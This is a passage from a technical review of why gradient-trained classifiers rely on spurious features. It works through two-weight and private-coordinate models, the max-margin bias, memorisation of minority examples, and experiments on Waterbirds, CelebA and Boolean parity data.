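At p = 0.5 there is no correlation, so both numerators are zero and the spurious feature has no influence. At p = 0.95 the numerators are 0.47 and 2.94. For the four-point dataset, the full version of the theorem bounds the share between about 0.14/ln t and 2.9/ln t, a range of more than a factor of 20, while the exact solution tends to 1.47/ln t. The theorem therefore establishes the 1/ln t decay for a much wider class of tasks and shows that reliance grows with p, but its bounds are too loose to predict the share at a particular time.

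Their explanation of the result is close to the freezing argument. At the start of training, all the examples have about the same loss, so the first updates increase the spurious weight in proportion to 2p − 1. They write that later gradients have decayed so much that removing this component takes exponentially long. That doesn't fit their own solution of the four-point case, in which the spurious weight increases throughout training and only its share of the output declines.

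They also simulated the four-point task, with 2,048 training points, cross-entropy loss, batches of 32 and a learning rate of 0.001. They plotted s/√(c² + s²), which nearly equals the spurious share when that share is small. For several values of p, the curve seemed to level off well above zero, and it levelled off higher when p was larger.

The two-weight solution explains why the curve looks flat. With these settings, an epoch has 64 steps and advances t by 0.064. We calculate that at p = 0.95, reaching a share of 0.2 takes about 56,000 epochs and reaching 0.1 takes about 89 million. On a linear time axis, such a curve is hard to distinguish from one that has stopped changing.

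### Adding copies of the majority

To test whether statistical skew also affects neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues needed a training set without geometric skew, so they varied only the number of copies of each image. Their balanced control set had two copies of each image, one with the spurious feature agreeing with the label and one with it disagreeing. For the skewed set, they added many more copies of the majority images. The extra copies introduce a correlation but no new images, so they can't change which classifiers fit the data or how large their margins are.

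The first experiment used MNIST images of handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. The spurious feature was an extra image channel whose pixels were either all off or all at the same brightness. The same 30,000 images were used to build a control set of 60,000 and a skewed set of 330,000, in which the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1. A small fully connected network was trained on each set.

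The second experiment used CIFAR-10 and a 20-layer ResNet. Each image had lines drawn through its middle in one of ten colour patterns, one for each class. In the control set, each of 5,000 images appeared once with every pattern, making 50,000 in total. The skewed set had 455,000 images, most of them duplicates whose pattern matched the class. Nagarajan and colleagues report a 10 to 1 ratio of matching to non-matching images, but their counts give about 9 to 1.

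In both experiments, the network trained on the skewed set lost more accuracy than the control when the spurious feature's brightness and its correlation with the label changed at test time. The amount of training is unlikely to explain this, because with the number of epochs fixed, the skewed MNIST set gives 5.5 times as many steps as the control, and in the linear theory more steps mean less reliance on the spurious feature.

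The design isolates the effect of the majority's size, but it can't distinguish a balance point from frozen weights. Both predict that extra majority copies leave more spurious weight at the end of training, and Nagarajan and colleagues compared only finished networks. Other mechanisms may also have been at work, because on CIFAR-10 even the control network, whose training set had neither kind of skew, was not fully robust to changes in the lines. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect causes specific to how neural networks learn.

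A third experiment tracked the weights of a linear classifier during training. The classifier predicted a person's level of obesity from 20 features, with use of public transport as the spurious feature. Each of the two training sets had 500 examples and equal numbers of distinct people in the majority and minority groups, but duplicated examples raised the majority's share to 75% in one set and 85% in the other. Training ran for up to 10,000 epochs, well past zero training error. The spurious part of the weight vector approached its final value near zero very slowly, and more slowly in the 85% set. This agrees with the theory on data with realistic core features, but the plot shows only the spurious weight relative to the whole vector, so we can't tell whether the weight itself fell.

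### Two proposed remedies

Nagarajan and colleagues suggest two ways to counter statistical skew, one of which is to sample minority examples more often. In the two-weight model, this changes the effective p to 0.5 and moves the balance point to zero, so the majority examples no longer sustain any spurious weight.

They also suggest weight decay because it greatly speeds up convergence to the max-margin classifier. But Soudry and colleagues note that the regularised solution generally approaches that classifier only as the penalty shrinks to zero, so a penalty of fixed strength doesn't lead all the way there. When we add weight decay to the two-weight model, again with a coefficient of 0.0001, we calculate that the weights settle at c = 6.52 and s = 1.27 for p = 0.95.

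The spurious weight is then somewhat below the balance point, but the core weight has stopped growing, and the spurious share stays at 0.195 permanently. Unlike an unpenalised run, a penalised one can plateau in this way. Without the penalty, the share would have fallen below 0.195 by about t = 4,400, so weight decay of this strength does slightly more harm than good over a very long run.

### Removing the slowdown

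If vanishing gradients kept the spurious weight in place, cancelling their effect should let the weight change. Normalised gradient descent does this by dividing each step by the size of the gradient or by the loss. This stops the steps from shrinking as the examples saturate, without changing the direction of each step.

Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied how fast gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier. They measured the gap between the largest possible margin and the current one, with margins divided by the norm of the weights. With a fixed step size, ordinary gradient descent shrinks this gap at a rate of 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. They proved that if each gradient is divided by the loss and the step sizes decrease as 1/√(t + 1), the rate under the exponential loss improves to ln t/√t.

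Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, show that with a constant step size the classifier's direction converges at a rate of ln(n)/ln t, where n is the number of training examples, and that this rate can't be improved in general. They also prove a faster rate of ln(n)/t for more aggressive step sizes. *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration* (2021) uses momentum to reach a rate of about 1/t². *Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling* (2023) claims an exponential rate in its title. The 1/ln t decay is thus a property of ordinary gradient descent, and a different step-size rule avoids it.

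Nacson and colleagues found that normalisation also helps neural networks. On MNIST, the training loss of a two-layer network stagnated under ordinary gradient descent once the gradients became small, but kept falling with normalised steps, which reduced test error from 1.91% to 1.4%. On CIFAR-10, normalised steps reduced a larger network's error from 9.90% to 6.93%, although standard training with small batches, momentum and weight decay did better, at 4.45%. Small gradients evidently hold back ordinary gradient descent in these networks. The tasks had no planted spurious feature, so we have to return to the linear model to see the effect on spurious weights.

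In the two-weight model, the push on the core weight equals the loss. Dividing by the loss therefore makes the core weight grow by exactly the step size each time, with no slowdown. The equation for the spurious weight becomes

change in s = step size × (majority pull − minority pull)/(majority pull + minority pull)

The factor exp(−c) cancels out of the fraction, so saturation no longer affects the motion. But the fraction is still zero where the two pulls are equal, so the balance point is still ½ ln(p/(1 − p)). With very small steps, the pair of weights follows the same path under normalised and ordinary gradient descent, but at different speeds.

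We calculate that, for p = 0.95, the spurious share falls to 0.1 after 65 steps with the step sizes of Nacson and colleagues, and after 57 million steps of ordinary gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1. At that point, the core weight is 14.7 and the spurious weight is 1.47 in both runs.

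## When the long-run solution itself uses the spurious feature

In the two-weight model, longer training always helps eventually, because training approaches a classifier that gives the spurious feature no weight. With real data, the max-margin classifier may itself use the spurious feature. In that case, gradient descent keeps adding spurious weight for as long as it runs, and a faster optimiser reaches the bad solution sooner.

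The long-run solution can use the spurious feature when a network is able to memorise its minority examples. Each example in the four-point dataset has only a core input and a spurious input, so the classifier can get the minority right only if the core weight outgrows the spurious weight. Images contain far more, including details found in no other training image. A network can use those details to fit the 240 minority images of Waterbirds one by one, and rely on the background for the other 4,555.

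### Why a small minority is cheap to fit

The max-margin classifier is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, so whether it uses a feature depends on how much that feature reduces the weight needed on other features. Nagarajan and colleagues use this to explain how geometric skew makes the classifier rely on the spurious feature.

They start from an experiment on MNIST, in which they converted each digit image into 50,000 random features (randomly weighted sums of the pixels, with negative results set to zero). This is enough for a linear classifier to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 without error. When they computed the max-margin classifier for training sets of different sizes, the norm of the weights had to be larger for sets with more examples. They found the same with two classes of CIFAR-10. They don't have an explanation, but suspect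 that larger training sets contain more of the rare and difficult examples.

Let w_all be the shortest weight vector that uses only core features and gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Let w_min be the shortest one that does this for the minority examples alone. Since the minority is small, w_min is much shorter than w_all. Suppose w_min has norm 2, w_all has norm 10, and the spurious input is +1 or −1.

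A classifier that uses only the core features has a squared norm of 10² = 100. A classifier that also gives the spurious feature a weight of 1 can have a much smaller norm. The spurious feature then supplies the whole required margin on every majority example and subtracts 1 from the margin on every minority example. The core weights therefore have to give the minority examples a margin of 2, which 2 × w_min does. This classifier meets the margin requirement on every example if w_min doesn't misclassify any majority examples, a condition that the full theorem includes. Its squared norm is 1² + (2 × 2)² = 17. The max-margin classifier has a squared norm of at most 17, so it can't be the one that uses only core features.

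The solution's spurious weight, s, must be at least 0.59, because the core weights still have to supply a margin of at least 1 − s on every example. That takes a norm of at least 10(1 − s), and the total norm is at most √17, or about 4.12. The spurious weight is also at most 4, because the core weights have to give the minority a margin of 1 + s. That takes a norm of at least 2(1 + s), which can't exceed 10.

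The general result is Theorem 1 of Nagarajan and colleagues. If q is the norm of w_min divided by the norm of w_all, the spurious weight of the max-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√q ≤ s ≤ 1/q − 1

The lower bound requires, roughly, that the minority needs less than half the norm the majority needs. The printed bound is also weaker than the one established in the proof. In the proof the ratio is squared under the root, so when the norms are large the bound is close to 1 − 2q. At q = 0.2 the printed bound is 0.11, while the proof gives about 0.6.

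As the minority shrinks, q falls towards 0 and the lower bound rises towards 1. With a spurious weight of 1, changing the background lowers the margin by 2, so a training example with a margin of 1 would be misclassified. When the minority is as hard to fit as the whole training set, q is 1, the upper bound is 0, and the classifier does not use the spurious feature. Between these extremes, the bounds are too far apart to predict much.

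In the MNIST task, Nagarajan and colleagues added a spurious input of +100 or −100, about a tenth of the size of the digit features, and varied its correlation with the label from p = 0.5 to p = 1 in the training set. At test time the spurious input always pointed to the wrong class. The accuracy of the max-margin classifier fell steadily as p rose. This is clear evidence that spurious weight is not always left over from early training, because the max-margin classifier is what training would reach after infinite time.

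The evidence for neural networks is less direct. Their margin isn't well defined, so they measured how far the weights had moved from their starting values by the time the network fitted the training set. The distance grew with the number of examples for a fully connected network on MNIST and for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a fixed learning rate. With Adam and a decaying learning rate, the distance levelled off, which they attribute to the decay.

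They also trained a network to separate cats from dogs, tinting nearly all of the 18,000 training images blue and about one in a thousand green, and then tested it on green images only. Accuracy dropped by 20 percentage points or more, even though the tints were assigned independently of the label. Their explanation is that the green and blue channels both contain the picture at different strengths, so the difference between the channels predicts the label for blue images but misleads for green ones. With only about twenty green images to fit, training did little to penalize using that difference. The failure was milder when a tenth of the training images were green.

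### A model with private details

We can't infer from the norms of w_all and w_min how the classifier will classify a minority image outside the training set. For that, we can extend the two-weight model with an illustration of our own.

The core input is c times the label, where c is now the strength of the core signal, not the core weight. The spurious input is +1 or −1, as before. Each of the n minority examples also has a private coordinate, an input that has size r for that example and is zero for all others. It represents the details specific to that image. We ignore the majority's private coordinates for now.

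Let u be the core weight, s the spurious weight and v the weight on each private coordinate (by symmetry they are all equal, once we give each the sign of its example's label). The margin conditions are

majority: cu + s ≥ 1

minority: cu − s + rv ≥ 1

and the max-margin classifier minimises u² + s² + nv². At the minimum both conditions hold with equality. Subtracting one from the other gives rv = 2s, so the private details have to supply twice the spurious weight, once to cancel it and once to replace the margin it supplies to the majority. Substituting v = 2s/r turns the squared norm into

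u² + Ks², where K = 1 + 4n/r²

K is the price of spurious weight. One unit costs 1 for the weight itself and 4n/r² for memorising the minority examples it gets wrong. Minimising under the remaining condition cu + s = 1 gives u = cKs, and therefore

s = 1/(1 + Kc²)

An unseen minority example has private details of its own, but the classifier has no weights for them. Its margin is only

cu − s = (Kc² − 1)/(Kc² + 1)

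so the classifier gets it right only if Kc² is above 1. The spurious share is 1/(Kc²), so this is the same as saying that the share must be below 1.

With n = 240, as in Waterbirds, and r = 10, K is 10.6. The table compares a strong core signal with a weak one.

| Core signal (c) | Core contribution | Spurious weight | Contribution of private details | Margin of training minority | Margin of unseen minority |
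|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 1 | −0.40 |

Both classifiers fit every training example with the same margin, and the core feature is perfectly predictive in both. With c = 1, the classifier hardly needs the private details. With c = 0.2, it gets every unseen minority example wrong, because using the weak core signal requires a large weight and memorising the 240 exceptions takes less total weight. The change happens at c = 0.31. More minority examples also help. With c = 0.2, the classifier gets unseen ones right once n exceeds 600.

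The weak case agrees with the theorem, but the bounds are loose. The norm of w_all is 5 and the norm of w_min is 1.48, so q is 0.30. The printed lower bound is then negative and rules nothing out. The version in the proof gives a lower bound of 0.37, and the upper bound is 2.4. The true value, 0.70, lies between them.

### Why more training adds spurious weight

The weights eventually grow like the max-margin weights times ln t, so in the weak case a tenfold increase in training time adds about 1.6 to the spurious weight and 0.7 to the core contribution. This lowers the margin of an unseen minority example by 0.9, and the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

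The spurious weight has no balance point here, and in the long run it must grow in step with the weights on the private details. Those weights grow in proportion to the minority gradient, while the spurious weight grows in proportion to the majority pull minus the minority pull. Together with rv = 2s, this means the majority pull must exceed the minority pull by a fraction r²/(2n), or 21% in the example. Both pulls fade as the examples saturate, but the majority pull remains larger by this fraction.

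In this case, vanishing gradients offer some protection because they slow the growth of the spurious weight. A method that removes the slowdown, such as normalised gradient descent, would speed up that growth. Giving the minority examples more weight in the loss changes the path of training but not the classifier it converges to, because the max-margin classifier depends only on which examples the training set contains.

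We can't determine from the model how strong the core signal is in a real network or how easily the network can memorise an image. We chose the values of c and r for illustration. But the model predicts that a network with more capacity to memorise should do worse on the minority, all else being equal.

### Larger models and the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues studied the effect of model size in 2020. For CelebA, they trained ten-layer ResNets with widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they took image features from a fixed ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, and fitted a linear classifier on between 1 and 10,000 random projections of them. In the main experiments, they reweighted the loss by dividing each example's loss by its group's share of the training set, so that all four groups counted equally. They also repeated the experiments without reweighting.

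| Dataset | Training loss | Worst-group test error, best small model | Worst-group test error, large models with zero training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | reweighted | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | reweighted | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| CelebA | plain | over 50% | over 50% |
| Waterbirds | plain | about 44% | about 44% |

The best small models under the reweighted loss did not fit all the training data. On CelebA, the network of width 1 misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group. On Waterbirds, the best classifier used 90 projections and misclassified 17.7% of its worst training group. Larger models reached zero training error and had lower average test error, but did much worse on the smallest groups.

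Under plain training, size made little difference because models of every size did badly. A small model can't memorise the minority, but misclassifying a few per cent of the examples adds little to the plain loss. So the harm from a larger model is that it removes the benefit of reweighting.

The large models failed even though equal group weights remove the statistical skew, so the failure must have another cause, and memorisation is the natural candidate.

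Sagawa and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 3,000 examples, 90% of them from the majority. The core and spurious features each had 100 dimensions, and the core features were much noisier. Here too, a small model had the lowest worst-group error (28.5%), while large models levelled off at about 55%. Larger models no longer did worse when the spurious features were replaced with pure noise, when the two groups were the same size, or when the spurious features were noisy enough.

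Their theory is close to the private-coordinate model, except that all examples have private details and the core feature is noisy. A classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority, while one that uses the core feature has to memorise every example in either group on which noise makes that feature misleading. Because memorising an example adds to the norm, the max-margin classifier uses whichever feature leaves fewer examples to memorise.

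They prove that the worst-group error of the max-margin classifier is then at least two thirds, given enough noise inputs. Without any noise inputs, a reweighted classifier can keep this error below one quarter. The theorem requires at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority one. Waterbirds has only 19, so the theorem doesn't cover it. At the lowest noise level the theorem allows, the core feature has the wrong sign on about 16% of all examples, by our calculation, whereas minority examples make up at most 0.05%.

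The assumption that the core feature is noisy is also doubtful for Waterbirds, where the bird is usually easy to see. Sagawa and colleagues point out that the core feature might instead be accurate but need a classifier with a large norm, a case they leave to future work. The private-coordinate model with c = 0.2 is a simple example of this case and shows that the failure doesn't require noise.

One of their interventions fits the memorisation account especially well. They discarded examples at random until every group was as small as the smallest one, instead of giving the minority more weight. This left 3.4% of the CelebA training set and 4.6% of the Waterbirds one. Larger models now did better on the worst group. A large CelebA network reached a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted model, with about the same average error.

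Reweighting and discarding both balance the groups, so it may seem odd that they have such different effects. The private-coordinate model reproduces the difference if we give private details to the majority as well. With m majority examples, the spurious weight of the max-margin classifier is proportional to

r²/n − r²/m

At c = 0.2, with the 4,555 majority images of Waterbirds, the spurious weight is 0.63 instead of 0.70, so ignoring those images' private details made little difference. If we cut the majority to 240, the spurious weight is exactly zero and unseen examples of both groups have a margin of 0.16. Discarding examples works because memorising the majority then takes the same weight norm as memorising the minority, whereas reweighting doesn't change the norm needed for either group.

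Strong weight decay also helped the large reweighted models, at a strength that prevented them from fitting the whole training set. It didn't help with plain training. We would expect this if the large models fail by memorising, because preventing memorisation is useful only when the loss also keeps the model from ignoring the minority.

### Larger models under plain training

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) asked the same question about plain training, with a much wider range of networks. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, a language model, and started from either pretrained or random weights. They used Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks, and MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They trained the networks until average training accuracy was at or near 100%.

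Larger networks did not do clearly worse on the worst group in any setting. With random initial weights, size made no difference. With pretrained weights, larger networks did steadily better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and about the same on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a pretrained 152-layer ResNet had a worst-group error about 18% lower than an 18-layer one.

This is compatible with the earlier study because the two used different training losses. Sagawa and colleagues had also found that increasing model size did no harm under plain training. When Pham and colleagues repeated the random-projection experiment on Waterbirds with the plain loss, worst-group error fell slightly as the model grew and then stayed near 50%, so performance was poor at every size, as before.

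The improvement in pretrained networks is new, however, and it shows that more capacity doesn't always increase reliance on the spurious feature. A larger pretrained network has more room to memorise than a smaller one, and it has usually learned better features from ImageNet, which may make the bird easier to separate from its surroundings. In the private-coordinate model, more room to memorise raises r, and better features raise c. If c doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the classifier gets unseen minority examples right even if r rises from 10 to 13.

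This reading would also explain why size didn't help networks that started from random weights, since they had no pretrained features to benefit from. But it is only an inference, because Pham and colleagues measured accuracy, not memorisation or the strength of the core signal, and left the effect of pretraining to later work.

Both studies compare finished models of different sizes and don't follow the spurious weight of a single model over time. They support the claim that some training sets favour a solution that uses the spurious feature, but they can't establish whether a given Waterbirds network is still moving towards such a solution late in training or its spurious weight has frozen.

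### Do memorised exceptions remove the incentive to learn?

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, argue that a spurious correlation is harmful mainly when combined with memorisation. They trained a classifier on artificial data with a correlation strength of 0.9 and a spurious feature five times the size of the core feature. Without noise inputs, the classifier learned the spurious feature first, then shifted to the core feature to fit the minority examples, and generalised well. When they added noise inputs, the classifier used them to fit the minority examples, reached almost zero loss, and failed on new minority examples.

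Both runs had the same correlation and the same easy spurious feature, so the comparison shows that an early preference for that feature did not guarantee a lasting one. The classifier stopped using the spurious feature when it could fit the minority examples only through the core feature.

They also state a theorem for linear classifiers with a weight penalty that shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. Without noise inputs, the trained classifier relies on the core feature alone. When the number of noise inputs, d, is much larger than the logarithm of the number of examples, its prediction on new examples follows the spurious feature completely.

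That condition appears too weak. It makes the noise of any two examples nearly perpendicular, but a linear classifier can't normally fit more than about 2d examples using d noise inputs unrelated to the labels. If the minority has many more than 2d examples, the classifier still needs the core feature. The result is more plausible when there are at least as many noise inputs as minority examples, which is also when the private-coordinate model is a reasonable approximation.

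On Waterbirds, Bayat and colleagues estimated how much including each image in the training set changes the probability the network gives that image's correct label. They used an approximation that avoids retraining the network thousands of times. The effect was larger for minority images, as expected if the network memorises them. This isn't conclusive, because removing one of only 56 waterbirds on land also removes some general information about how such images look.

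Their proposed remedy, memorisation-aware training, trains two networks on one half of the data each and has each predict the other half, so these predictions can't involve memorisation. The main network's loss then goes up for examples that the held-out predictions get wrong and down for those they get right. In their comparison, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% under plain training to 88.1% on Waterbirds, and from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA. Images in the minority groups also no longer had an unusually large effect on their own predictions. But the method also puts more emphasis on the minority, and they stopped training when worst-group validation accuracy stopped improving, so the gain can't be credited to reduced memorisation alone.

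Bayat and colleagues say that memorisation leaves the network with no incentive to learn the core feature, and drives the loss to zero so early that learning stops. The private-coordinate model supports only a weaker claim. Even with c = 0.2, the core weight is 1.49, about twice the spurious weight, and it keeps growing, but its contribution to the output never catches up.

In their theorem, training heads towards the memorising classifier, so a longer run leaves unseen minority examples misclassified by a growing margin. This also differs from the idea that learning stops too early, in which the vanishing loss merely interrupts the move to the core feature and a long enough run would eventually classify those examples correctly.

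## What happens to spurious neurons when a network learns the core feature late

If a network never sees the same example twice, memorising one example's details does not help with the next, so the network can get minority examples right only by learning the core feature. Training on fresh examples therefore isolates the case that the freezing argument is about, in which a network relies on the spurious feature first, learns the core feature later, and may or may not keep the old spurious weight.

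### Boolean data with an easy and a hard feature

Qiu and colleagues designed artificial data in which each input is a list of coordinates that are either +1 or −1. The core feature is a function of one set of coordinates and determines the label. The spurious feature is a simpler function of a second set and agrees with the label with probability p. The remaining coordinates are noise.

The experiments used two kinds of function. A parity multiplies its coordinates together, so flipping any one of them reverses the result, and knowing all but one doesn't help predict it. A staircase function is the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on, which a network can learn one term at a time. A function's degree is the number of coordinates it uses. The time a network needs to learn the function grows exponentially with the degree for parities, but only polynomially for staircases. In the main experiments,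 the spurious parity had degree 4 and the core parity degree 10, while the staircases had degrees 7 and 14.

The network learns the core parity late because its degree is higher than that of the spurious feature. Qiu and colleagues calculate that at the start of training, the gradient towards the spurious coordinates exceeds the gradient towards the core coordinates by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in degree. With staircases, the network instead learns parts of both features at the same time.

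The network had one hidden layer of 100 neurons. It was trained by stochastic gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, with fresh examples throughout and, by default, no weight decay.

Two correlations measure what the network learned, both computed on data in which the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time. The core correlation is the share of predictions that match the core feature minus the share that don't, so a value of 0.95 means 97.5% accuracy. The spurious correlation is the same calculation for the spurious feature. The decoded correlations measure how well each feature can be decoded, by scoring a new last layer fitted to predict that feature.

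Neither the core correlation nor the spurious correlation measures the size of the spurious weight. Suppose the core feature contributes 4 to the margin and the spurious feature contributes 1.5. The core feature then determines every prediction, so the core correlation is 1 and the spurious correlation is 0, even though the spurious feature still affects every output. Decodability doesn't measure reliance either, so Qiu and colleagues also tracked the weights.

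### Separate neurons for each feature

Late in training, the hidden neurons fell into two groups, those with larger weights on the spurious coordinates and those with larger weights on the core coordinates. The spurious neurons formed early, and almost all of them kept larger weights on the spurious coordinates. The network learned the core feature using neurons that had not picked up the spurious feature at the start.

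Qiu and colleagues explain why spurious neurons don't switch to the core feature. These neurons output zero unless the weighted sum of their inputs is positive. When a neuron's spurious weights are large enough, the core coordinates hardly affect whether it is active. For parities, they show that the contributions of different inputs to the gradient on its core weights then cancel when averaged over all inputs, provided the core part of the network responds equally strongly to every input. This gradient would therefore be zero even if no example's loss had saturated.

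The same division appeared in a four-layer network trained on staircases. It is harder to say what a neuron represents in an image network, so the last layer was refitted once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one, and the neurons that received sizeable weights were compared. On Waterbirds, 135 neurons received sizeable weights for the bird and 72 for the background, with 6 in common. On CelebA, the counts were 149 for hair colour and 134 for gender, with 12 in common. The two features can therefore be read from mostly different neurons, although the original last layer may still have combined them in another way.

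Whether the spurious neurons kept their weight depended on the strength of the spurious correlation. At high values such as 0.9, their total weight in both layers and the decoded spurious correlation stayed high after extended training. Adding a penalty on large weights did not change this. At about 0.6, both the weight and the decoded correlation fell as the network learned the core feature.

A strong spurious correlation also delayed learning of the core feature. The number of epochs needed to reach a core correlation of 0.95 hardly depended on p up to about 0.8, then rose steeply. Even at p = 0.99, though, the network eventually fitted the core function perfectly. But with fixed training sets of 20,000 parity examples, many runs ended with a low core correlation, as we would expect if the networks had memorised the examples instead of learning the core function.

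A network can therefore keep weight on spurious neurons and still compute the core function with full accuracy. In the trained parity network, the average last-layer weight was 0.97 for spurious neurons and 1.53 for core neurons. For staircases, the averages were 0.77 and 1.38. Refitting the last layer on balanced data cut the average for spurious neurons to 0.01, so the network did not need the spurious weight to fit the task.

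The timing is evidence against saturation as the reason spurious neurons stop developing. Qiu and colleagues report that the network's learning of the spurious feature levels off when the core correlation begins to exceed the spurious correlation. If the network gets every majority example right, the two correlations are equal when it gets half of the minority examples right. At that point, many minority examples have margins near zero, where the gradient is about half its maximum size. Saturation could still have slowed later changes, but it can't have caused a plateau that began this early.

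### The persistence argument

Qiu and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation of why the spurious weight survives. They assume that the network's output is the sum of a spurious part and a core part, and that each part responds with the same strength to every input. The margins are then c + s and c − s, as in the two-weight model, and the average loss, leaving out a constant factor, is

L = p · log(1 + exp(−(c + s))) + (1 − p) · log(1 + exp(−(c − s)))

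For a fixed c, a single value of s minimizes this loss. That value is log(p/(1 − p)) when c = 0, and it shrinks as c grows but remains positive at every finite c. If we assume that the spurious part stays at its best value as the core part develops, some spurious weight must remain, because no real training run reaches an infinite core contribution. The suggested practical upper limit for c is 15, which corresponds to a confidence above 99.999%.

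They state that the best spurious contribution tends to zero as c tends to infinity. We can check this by setting the derivative of the loss with respect to s to zero, which gives

p/(1 + exp(c + s)) = (1 − p)/(1 + exp(c − s))

When c is large, the 1 in each denominator is negligible, and the condition becomes the one for the exponential loss, whose balance point is ½ log(p/(1 − p)). The best spurious contribution therefore tends to half its initial value, while the spurious share, s/c, tends to zero.

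We solved the condition for p = 0.95 at several values of c. The last column gives the gradient on the core feature relative to its value without a spurious correlation, calculated with a formula from Qiu and colleagues.

| Core contribution (c) | Best spurious contribution (s) | Spurious share | Minority margin | Relative core gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | n/a | −2.94 | 19% |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 37% |
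| 4 | 1.51 | 0.38 | 2.49 | 43% |
| 15 | 1.47 | 0.10 | 13.53 | 44% |
| infinite | 1.47 | 0 | infinite | 44% |

Most of the decline happens before c reaches 4. At the suggested practical maximum of 15, the best value is already indistinguishable from its limit, so a larger core contribution would not lower it further.

The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion but changes the reason for it. The paper attributes the spurious weight's survival to training ending too soon. The corrected calculation implies that the weight would survive unlimited training, because even a network with an enormous core contribution has a lower loss with s = 1.47 than with s = 0. The paper's closing remark, that spurious weights tend to converge to significant values when the correlation is strong, is more consistent with this result than with a limit of zero.

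Qiu and colleagues assume that the spurious part stays at its best value. That value halves as the network learns the core feature, so they are assuming the spurious part can still move, and their argument doesn't show that weights freeze. A weight that froze before the core feature emerged would stay at 2.94. For parities, one could distinguish these cases by flipping a single spurious coordinate, which reverses the spurious feature and leaves the core feature unchanged. The output should change by 2s, which is about 2.9 at the balance point and 5.9 for a frozen weight.

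The calculation also doesn't explain part of their data. The best spurious contribution halves at both p = 0.6 (from 0.41 to 0.20) and p = 0.9 (from 2.20 to 1.10), yet the experiments found a decline in the spurious neurons only at p = 0.6. One possible reason is that the decoded correlation is insensitive to halving when the feature starts out strong. The weights would also change less than the output, because the spurious contribution is a product of weights from two layers. If both layers shrink by the same proportion, each has to shrink by only 29% to halve the product. Another possible reason is that training removes the excess slowly at high p.

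### How long the excess lasts

We can estimate how long small gradients delay this decline by solving the two-weight model from a different starting point. The core weight still starts at zero, but the spurious weight now starts at 2.94 instead of zero, as if the network had fully adjusted to the spurious feature. The loss is cross-entropy and p is 0.95. The two groups' margins again evolve independently, so we can calculate both without simulating the run. As before, t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

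| Time (t) | Core weight (c) | Spurious weight (s) | Best s for that c | Minority margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.94 | 2.94 | −2.94 |
| 39 | 2.26 | 2.26 | 1.69 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.51 | 1.82 | 1.53 | 1.69 |
| 1,000 | 6.04 | 1.51 | 1.48 | 4.53 |
| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.48 | 1.47 | 6.90 |

Training error reaches zero at t = 39, when the spurious weight is 2.26. Further training eventually removes 0.79 of this, and the other 1.47 remains permanently. The freezing argument applies to some extent to the 0.79, because the weight lags behind its best value and the gradients that reduce it are shrinking. By t = 1,000, or 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the excess is down to 0.04.

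At t = 100, the spurious weight is larger than the balance point predicts, and a researcher could reasonably attribute the difference to small gradients. At t = 1,000, the weight no longer changes, but it would be wrong to attribute this to small gradients.

These times hold only if the two features have the same scale and the core weight can grow from the start. A network that must learn a core parity of ten coordinates takes far longer to reach positive margins on the minority examples. But during this delay those examples are still misclassified and have large gradients, so the delay does not protect the spurious weight from being reduced.

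### The XOR model

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model, two of the d inputs determine the label, and a third is the spurious feature. Both layers of the network train together on fresh batches with the logistic loss, which is binary cross-entropy up to a constant factor. Their analysis divides training into phases and doesn't assume that the network has already split into two parts.

In a very short first phase, each neuron's weight on the spurious input takes the same sign as its output weight. The two weights then reinforce each other's growth, and the spurious weight grows exponentially. The core weights also grow exponentially, but they start with a disadvantage of about √d. At the end of this second phase, the network predicts from the spurious input alone, with positive margins on the majority and negative margins of similar size on the minority.

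The final phase takes up most of the training time. The change in a neuron's spurious weight at each step is now proportional to

p − 1/(1 + exp(−γ))

where γ is the average size of the margins. As γ grows, the majority examples saturate and this difference shrinks. It reaches zero at γ = log(p/(1 − p)), the balance point for a network with no core feature. The core weights hardly grow during this phase, because large margins suppress their gradients too.

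Their starvation theorem relies on this phase and requires the minority share to shrink faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs d grows. The balance point is then so high that the spurious weight is still rising towards it when the period covered by the proof ends. The network misclassifies nearly all minority examples throughout that period, so the theorem doesn't cover the phase after zero training error.

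LaBonte and Muthukumar studied a fixed correlation strength using simulations and an idealised calculation, which they describe as preliminary evidence. They trained networks on 100 inputs with batches of 5,000 fresh examples. When the minority share was large enough, the spurious weights rose and then fell, and several neurons began to learn the core feature around step 500. The network again divided into core and spurious neurons, with more core neurons when the minority was larger. In other runs with 50 neurons, the average margins of both groups became positive and the network eventually classified both perfectly. The spurious feature did not disappear completely, even at weak correlations.

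The paper attributes the fall in the spurious weights to overshooting, saying that the weights grow past the point where the majority and minority pulls balance, so the minority pull becomes stronger and reverses the growth. But in the paper's single-neuron calculation, the spurious weight approaches this balance point steadily and doesn't overshoot while the core feature is absent. A moving balance point would explain the fall more simply. As core neurons begin to contribute, the best spurious contribution drops towards half its original value, and the weights fall with it.
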